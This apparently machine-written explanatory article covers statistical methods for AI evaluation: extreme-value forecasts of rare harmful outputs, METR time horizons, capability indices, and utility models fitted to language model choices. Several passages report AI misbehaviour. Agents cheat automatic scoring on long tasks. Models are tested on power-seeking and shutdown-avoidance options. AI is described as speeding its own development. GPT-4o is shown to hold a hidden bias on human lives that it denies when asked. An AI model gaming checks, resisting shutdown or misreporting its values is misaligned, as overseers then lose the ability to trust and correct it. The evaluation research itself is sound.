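Safety testers face the same problem with rare failures instead of rare successes. If 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a test this size would miss a rate that high about 5% of the time. At 0.3%, a million uses would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a failure likely. A test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred.

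Measuring a very low failure rate directly takes many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes about ten million runs to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. On simple arithmetic problems, they reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156 by sampling more often from the inputs that cause failures and correcting for this afterwards. The effort can be worthwhile because language models that all scored above 99.9% differed in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4.

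Repeated sampling also reveals failures that a single answer per prompt misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave language models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% with the single answer to 64% with 10,000 samples.

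### The extreme-value method

Sampling can measure the risk of the prompts in a test, but a forecast has to cover riskier prompts outside the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method based on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century.

For each test prompt they measure p, the probability that the response shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single response, because a prompt with p = 0.001 is closer to failure than one with p = 0.000001 even if both produce a harmless answer. They convert p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that among the riskiest prompts, the share S of prompts scoring above ψ follows

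ln S = uψ + v

with u negative. This straight line is the approximate tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that extreme value theory allows for the largest values. Jones and colleagues fit u and v to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has p of at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in rarity has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the assumption, every further tenfold increase also multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

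Most of their tests used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from the same source, for Claude models from 2024. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

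They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when each of up to 500,000 prompts receives one response, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. This chance can be high even if no prompt is risky by itself. For example, if each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes all other phrasings of the same content. A smaller test, which sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword, had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under many different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were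 off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They caution that such choices may not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and these larger sets were still small enough to serve as tests themselves. The line can easily be extended to billions of prompts, but its accuracy at that scale remains unchecked.

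### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset. For eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, they measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast of the highest probability was too low for every model at one or more deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no clear trend with model size.

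These factors make the method look worse than it usually would, because each comes from the least favourable deployment size and from a test of 44 prompts, less than half the size of the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. The direction of the error is not predictable either. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, which used a similar score and deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

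Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. The ten highest scores are partly luck, which tends to make the forecast too high under the usual fitting procedure. The tail may also be curved, so the forecast is too high if scores level off near a maximum and too low if they rise faster than the line. The most dangerous error arises when the test contains none of the riskiest kind of prompt, because a line fitted to the common prompts carries no information about the rare ones. If the riskiest kind makes up 0.32% of prompts, a test of 44 prompts contains none 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 contains at least one 94% of the time.

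Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They estimated p for 7,725 prompts, used a random 30% to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. But this held-out test involved very little extrapolation. The larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller, and because the prompts were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, rewordings of the same request appeared in both sets.

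### Different prompts, impossible items and users who adapt

A language model's failure rate depends on the mix of prompts it receives. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates of the same rare behaviour varied substantially between artificial prompt distributions, and it does not present its figures as rates in deployment. Rates measured on real traffic avoid the mismatch between artificial and real prompts, but are less precise for the rarest events.

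Failures often cluster on a few inputs, so the overall failure rate depends even more on the mix of prompts. In one of the arithmetic problems that Kim and colleagues varied, the value 2/7 accounted for 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures. If an input makes up 5% of prompts and causes 80% of failures, doubling its share raises the failure rate by nearly 80%. Rewording a request can also change its failure rate. For one request that Angell and colleagues tested, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

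Checking that the test prompts resemble the deployment prompts overall does little to prevent underestimating rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures while the worst prompts in a large deployment are arbitrarily riskier than one would estimate from the test. When they fitted the line to the mildest prompts and forecast the result for harsher ones, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

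Items with no chance of success cause the opposite error. A pass@k curve fitted without them keeps rising towards 100%, while the true curve levels off below it. The extreme-value line has the same problem because it implies that the highest p approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows. For a behaviour the language model cannot produce, such as giving instructions it does not know, the forecast will eventually be far too high as prompts are added.

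The formula for pass@k assumes that every attempt is an independent draw with the same p. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, and Jones and colleagues assume users who do not adapt. Real users read the answer and try something else, and a coding agent reads the error message before its next attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 10% if p stays at 0.01, but about 43% if p starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.01 with each attempt. A test that measured only first attempts could not distinguish these two cases.

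## Task length and calendar time

Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into a language model, so they plot capability against release date, which is public. This requires a measure that works for both weak models from 2019 and strong ones from 2026, and any single benchmark is too hard for the weak models or too easy for the strong ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

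### The success curve and the trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The equation resembles the two-parameter model of item response theory, except that task difficulty comes from human times rather than the agents' answers.

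Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than h, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the agent succeeds 23% of the time. For an 80% chance of success, the log-odds must be 1.39, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than h, or about 12 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues then fit a straight line to log h against release date. If h doubles every 207 days, a one-hour horizon grows to four hours in 414 days, and success on four-hour tasks rises from 23% to 50%.

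The success curve is based on the assumption that human time predicts difficulty for an agent well, which anyone can check by running more tasks. Running more tasks can't confirm the assumption behind the trend line, that whatever has raised h so far will continue at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates aren't used to estimate h.

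Errors also affect the two fits differently. If all the human times are double their true values, every h doubles too, but the doubling time stays the same and forecasts are off by only one doubling. If only the times for hard tasks are too long, the doubling time is wrong.

Calendar time is also only a proxy for the causes of progress, such as compute, better methods and spending. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that the recent fast growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

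### The original trend

The 2025 study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the others were software tasks lasting between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Kwa and colleagues paid professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks, and set t to the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had only researchers' estimates of the time. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

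The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trusted the doubling time more than any single horizon, because a task set that happens to be easy raises every agent's horizon together.

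These figures are out of date. METR (2026) introduced a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had included a penalty that made the curves too flat. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and METR's current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

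### Beyond the longest task

None of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, while the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. This is because, with β = 0.6, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours still solves 37% of 30-hour tasks, so the data cover little of the lower half of its curve. An agent with a horizon of 32 hours has a better than even chance on every task in the set, so h is itself an extrapolation.

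The newest models have reached that region. For *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgement mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic.

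METR extended the measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models for capabilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks raise the upper limit of the measurement, but they make human completion times harder to obtain, since few professionals will spend weeks on a test.

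Long tasks also give agents more ways to cheat the automatic scoring. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on Time Horizon 1.1 tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Such cheating inflates h most for the strongest agents.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

Even within the range of the tasks, h depends on modelling choices that have little to do with the agent. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the agent succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its success rate. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%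 and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The choice of tasks matters more. METR estimates that it often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because those tasks included a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model is very good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

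Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the true time for a task, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than they seem, which inflates the highest horizons. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

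In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts shifts horizons in the other direction, raising them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time as well.

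Kwa and colleagues had already encountered a distortion of this kind. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. Annotators had guessed the SWE-bench task times and underestimated the easiest tasks most, which made weak agents look weaker and growth look faster.

Nguyen and Fithian examined the assumption behind all these numbers, that difficulty rises linearly with log human time. They used 26 language models' answers to estimate the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks, and let the relation between difficulty and log human time take any smooth rising shape. The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold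 increases.

The flexible curve scored better than the straight line on all twelve measures of held-out prediction. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction does not change current horizons much. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's log horizons are almost a linear function of the abilities in their item response model (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track a real common ability, even where the conversion into minutes is doubtful. It is unknown whether the relation stays linear beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason why it should.

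### A constant chance of failure

The logistic curve is a convenient choice with no theory of why long tasks are harder. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple theory: an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, as measured in human time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, with h as the half-life:

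P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This constant-hazard model has one parameter per agent where the logistic curve has two. Engineers who study how long machines last often use a more general form, the Weibull curve, P = 2^(−(t/h)^k). With k = 1 it is the constant-hazard model, and with k below 1 the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Three agents with the same 60-minute horizon can differ greatly elsewhere:

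| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 18 seconds | 12 minutes | 23% |
| Constant hazard | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 9 seconds | 12 minutes | 16% |

Unlike the other two models, the constant-hazard model requires every agent's 80% horizon to be 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter, which counts against the pure form of the model. When METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results, the more flexible Weibull curve did about as well as the logistic, and a logistic curve with the same slope for all agents did best. These curves thus fit the data almost equally well, but they give different forecasts for long tasks and high reliability, where the forecasts matter most. METR does not report 99% horizons, because they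 would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on the choice of curve.

The risk of failure can fall during a task even if agents do not become more careful as they work. If tasks of the same length differ in risk, the agent fails the risky ones early, and the average risk of the remaining tasks falls. The same mechanism turns exponential curves for single items into a power law for a benchmark. METR's results for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all succeed less than 2% of the time. The time a task takes a human leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular agent.

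### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI avoids human time altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each language model one capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

score = σ(a(C − D))

This is again the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. It can compare language models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose all slopes are 1, and a model scores 73% on benchmark X and 27% on benchmark Y. Then Y is two units harder than X. A newer model that took only Y and scored 73% must be one unit above Y and three above X, so it should score 95% on X. This prediction depends on the gap between X and Y, which was estimated from the older model's scores. If the older model's developer had trained it specially for X, that estimate would be wrong, and so would every comparison that depends on it.

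A long chain of such links can span years of progress, even though few models were tested on both the earliest and the latest benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the resulting number is less interpretable, because a unit of C doesn't correspond to any amount of human work. An index with one number per model is probably also less accurate, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted similar scores best with two numbers per model.

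The most discussed break in trend is on a related index called AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on it since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes the same finding as progress on the ECI. METR thought AI itself had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

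Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all claims of this kind. Saying that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heat, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. The objection is partly right. Each unit on a logistic scale does have a fixed meaning, because it multiplies the odds by the same factor, and a ratio such as 1.9 stays the same if the origin or unit changes. But a different functional form would stretch some parts of the scale more than others and change the ratio.

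### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program scores most of them, whereas much real work depends on context and someone's judgement of the result. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved over time at a similar rate on both. This suggests that the messiness of real work shortens the time horizon more than it slows the horizon's growth, at least when the work is only moderately messy, as these tasks were.

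METR also tested agents on code changes from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. A one-hour horizon may thus correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the project. METR likewise compares its published horizons to the work of a new hire or freelancer. In follow-up work, it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

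Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of whether models succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relation between human time and success: METR's study of video understanding and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

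Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for an employee, even the two named in the title, which have the highest ECI scores.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted ECI scores into 80% time horizons and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, against roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

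The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of over 100 hours if the usual ratio holds, which is far longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1. The 80% figure is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as stated. Naam lists this among the objections to his comparison. For example, if 15% of the tasks people give the agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6 are impossible, it must solve 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon then drops from 12 minutes to 2.4 minutes, although its ability has not changed.

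### Earlier forecasts

The original trend, a doubling every 207 days, proved too slow. METR added o3 to its chart in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 310 days later. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the trend predicts 5.2 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's corrected estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The prediction is just below that interval, even though starting from o3, which was already above the trend, makes the prediction higher. A 129-day doubling time gives 9.7 hours, but METR estimated that rate partly from these same models.

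Forecasters who adjusted the trend by judgement have predicted both too much progress and too little. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of that year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged this forecast much too conservative. Time Horizon 1.1 does not reliably distinguish 24 hours from 40, so it cannot show how far off she was.

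Forecasts of the overall pace of progress are even harder to score. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI increasingly speeding up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), several of whom co-wrote that scenario, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. They base this on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Naam finds that the scenario's 80% horizons are over 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the speed of research at Anthropic and the second concerns the length of task that agents complete reliably elsewhere. The first also depends on a very rough estimate, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

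## Choice models: inferring utilities from what a model picks

Ability scores and time horizons describe how often a language model succeeds, but many requests have no single correct answer. When a user asks for a hotel or a birthday present, the language model has to choose among acceptable options. Choice models predict these choices by giving each option a utility, a number estimated from earlier choices. The larger the gap between two options' utilities, the more predictable the choice between them.

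### Utility plus noise

The standard equation is the random utility model. Each option i has a total utility

U_i = v_i + ε_i

where v_i is the fitted utility and ε_i is random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Without noise, the equation would predict the same choice every time, and a single exception would refute it.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) describes two views of the noise. Psychologists generally attributed it to fluctuations in the chooser's judgement. The economist Daniel McFadden treated each choice as deterministic and attributed the noise to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. Both views apply to language models. Random sampling of tokens makes answers fluctuate, and a language model set to always give its most probable answer will still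 depart from the fitted utilities if they leave out something that influences its choices.

The shape of the noise determines the formula for the choice probabilities. Suppose each ε is an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, the shape that also appeared in forecasts of the riskiest prompt. The probability that ε falls below x is then exp(−e^(−x)). Now give each option a time T = e^(−U), so that the option with the highest utility has the shortest time. The probability that T exceeds t works out as exp(−t·e^v), which is the formula for a random arrival at rate e^v. The choice is therefore like a race between independent arrivals, and each option's probability of coming first is its share of the total rate:

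P(i) = e^(v_i) / (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + … + e^(v_n))

This is the multinomial logit model. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With only two options, the formula reduces to

P(1 over 2) = σ(v_1 − v_2)

which is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It has the same form as the Rasch model, with the other option's utility in place of the item's difficulty. The psychologist Duncan Luce developed the version for many options in 1959, and McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) connected it to economic theory by making utility depend on measured attributes such as price and travel time. According to Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, McFadden used such a model to predict demand for the San Francisco area's BART railway before it opened. Koyejo also notes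 that the same equations underlie much of machine learning from human preferences, where utility goes by the name of reward.

The oldest version uses normal noise. Louis Thurstone published it in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, for people comparing such things as weights, handwriting samples and children's drawings. If the noise is independent and has standard deviations s_1 and s_2, then

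P(1 over 2) = Φ((v_1 − v_2)/√(s_1² + s_2²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a utility difference of 1 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the probability is 76%.

The normal and logistic curves are hard to tell apart except in the tails. Φ(x) and σ(1.702x) never differ by more than 0.01, which is why some item response models use the constant 1.702. But at x = 3, the normal curve gives the worse option a 0.13% chance and the logistic curve gives it 0.60%, so the choice of curve matters for predicting rare choices. Thurstone defined the utility scale as the spacing that makes the noise normal, so he didn't have to assume that it was. He added that experiments could check this definition, because only one shape of noise would give consistent spacings.

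His model also allows some options to be noisier than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he describes three specimens, each with 1.5 times the noise of the one before. The gap between the second and third is 1.5 times the gap between the first and second, yet people prefer the better specimen 71% of the time in both pairs. A fit that assumed equal noise would wrongly estimate the two gaps as equal.

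### What choices can identify

As with ability and difficulty, only differences in utility matter, so the origin of the scale is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because a difference of 2 with noise of size 1 predicts the same choices as a difference of 4 with noise of size 2. Both give a choice probability of σ(2), or 88%. Thurstone therefore took one specimen's value as the origin and its noise as the unit. Most logit software fixes the size of the noise instead.

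A larger fitted utility difference can mean a stronger preference or merely less noise. Suppose a language model answers with a single token, A or B. Doubling the sampling temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, halves the log-odds between the two tokens and so halves every fitted utility difference, even though the model's weights have not changed. Comparing the sizes of utilities between two language models is risky for the same reason, but ratios of utility differences within one model are safe because the size of the noise cancels out.

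Some noise in the choices is also necessary to measure anything beyond a ranking. If a language model always picks X over Y and Y over Z, we can't tell from its choices whether the difference in utility is larger between X and Y or between Y and Z.

### Adding another option

In the multinomial logit model, the ratio P(i)/P(j) equals e^(v_i − v_j), regardless of the other options. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the standard counterexample. A commuter takes the car or the bus with probability 1/2 each. The bus company then paints half its buses red and the other half blue. If the analyst enters the red and blue buses as separate options with the same utility, the model gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. But hardly anyone would give up driving because of the paint, so the probabilities should be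 close to 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each colour of bus.

The error comes from giving each colour of bus its own independent noise. Whatever makes a commuter dislike the red bus today, such as rain at the bus stop, applies to the blue one as well. Independent normal noise gives the same error, because three equally good options still get a probability of 1/3 each. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Hausman and Wise, 1978) solved the problem by letting the noise of similar options be correlated, which requires more parameters and heavier computation.

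Another reason to doubt the property for language models is that their utilities shift with the surrounding text. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 language models choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Some prompts included a cue that suggested pleasure, such as having just earned a small reward, and others included a practical cue, such as an ordinary purchase with no special reason. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version after a pleasure cue. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

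Sun and colleagues changed the framing and never added a third option, so this does not strictly violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But a third option is also text in the prompt, and it could shift the utilities of the other two just as a cue does. Anyone who uses utilities fitted to pairs to predict choices from longer lists needs to test whether it does.

Correcting for context is also difficult. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that pleasure cues make people give more weight to quality and less to price. Only 26% of the combinations of language model and cue changed in both of these ways, and 12% changed in the opposite way on both. Within each kind of cue, every language model analysed responded sensibly to price and quality, but knowing its utilities in one context was not enough to work them out in another.

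### Why beliefs have to be measured too

Most real choices have uncertain results, and then a choice depends on beliefs as well as utilities. Suppose a language model diagnoses an illness whenever it considers the probability p of illness high enough. A missed case has cost M and a false alarm has cost F. Diagnosing is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so at the threshold

M/F = (1 − p)/p

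If the language model starts to diagnose at a probability of 20%, a missed case is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad for it as a false alarm. But if 20% is the probability it reports when asked and 30% is the one that guides its choice, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The diagnoses are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which ratio is right. An evaluator who relied on the reported 20% would conclude that missed cases matter much more to the language model than they do.

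We therefore cannot infer beliefs and utilities separately from these choices. The easiest remedy is to ask the language model for the probability, but this works only if the model acts on the probability it reports. Another is to state the probabilities in the prompt, which helps if the language model accepts them.

### Utility Engineering

The best-known application to language models is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair ten times in each order and used the 20 answers to estimate the probability that the model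 preferred one outcome to the other.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that they had rarely compared. They fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, with a mean and a variance for each outcome, or 1,000 parameters in all. They then tested whether the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in other randomly chosen pairs.

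The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Accuracy rose with scale and, across language models, correlated at 0.76 with scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, became rarer with scale, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow.

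The held-out result is solid. One number per outcome summarises many choices, which would not be possible if the answers were random. But random choice is a weak baseline. Many of the pairs must have been easy, since any ranking with disasters at the bottom and large benefits at the top would predict them. The test pairs were new, but each outcome in them had already appeared in about 36 fitted pairs, so the test did not cover new outcomes. Because every question had two options, the study provides no evidence about the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

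Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed them after long programming logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals. This supports the overall ranking, but when the outcomes are as different as a mug and an asteroid, a high correlation is much weaker evidence about small gaps between similar outcomes.

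They also tested whether the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The discrepancy was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). Some lotteries stated the probabilities, while others described an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to judge how likely each result was. For the lotteries without stated probabilities, a discrepancy could come from the model's utilities or from its probability estimates.

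A language model's beliefs can affect its inferred utilities even when the options are not lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't specify a common starting point, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured might give a low utility to news of a cure. They saw little distortion of this kind in practice, but they did not measure the models' beliefs.

### Curves fitted to the utilities

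To compare amounts of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a second equation to the utilities:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here N is the number of units of a good X, such as lives saved in one country. Setting the utility curves for two goods equal gives an exchange rate between them. This calculation produced the study's most quoted result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

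An exchange rate can be extreme even when the preference behind it is mild. If two goods have the same a, the rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. A rate of ten requires Δb to be 2.3 times a. If a is 1 and every outcome has noise of 1, the language model picks the favoured country 95% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. If a is only 0.2 and the noise is the same, the exchange rate is still ten, but the model picks the favoured country just 63% of the time. The rate is high in the second case because the model hardly responds to the number of lives. The logarithmic curves often fit very well, but neither a good fit nor the exchange rate alone distinguishes the two cases.

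A separate experiment measured how language models discount the future. They chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and a logistic fit gave the later sum that was worth as much as $1,000 now. If $2,000 in a year is worth $1,000 today, the discount factor for one year is 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues then compared two curves for the discount factor D after n months:

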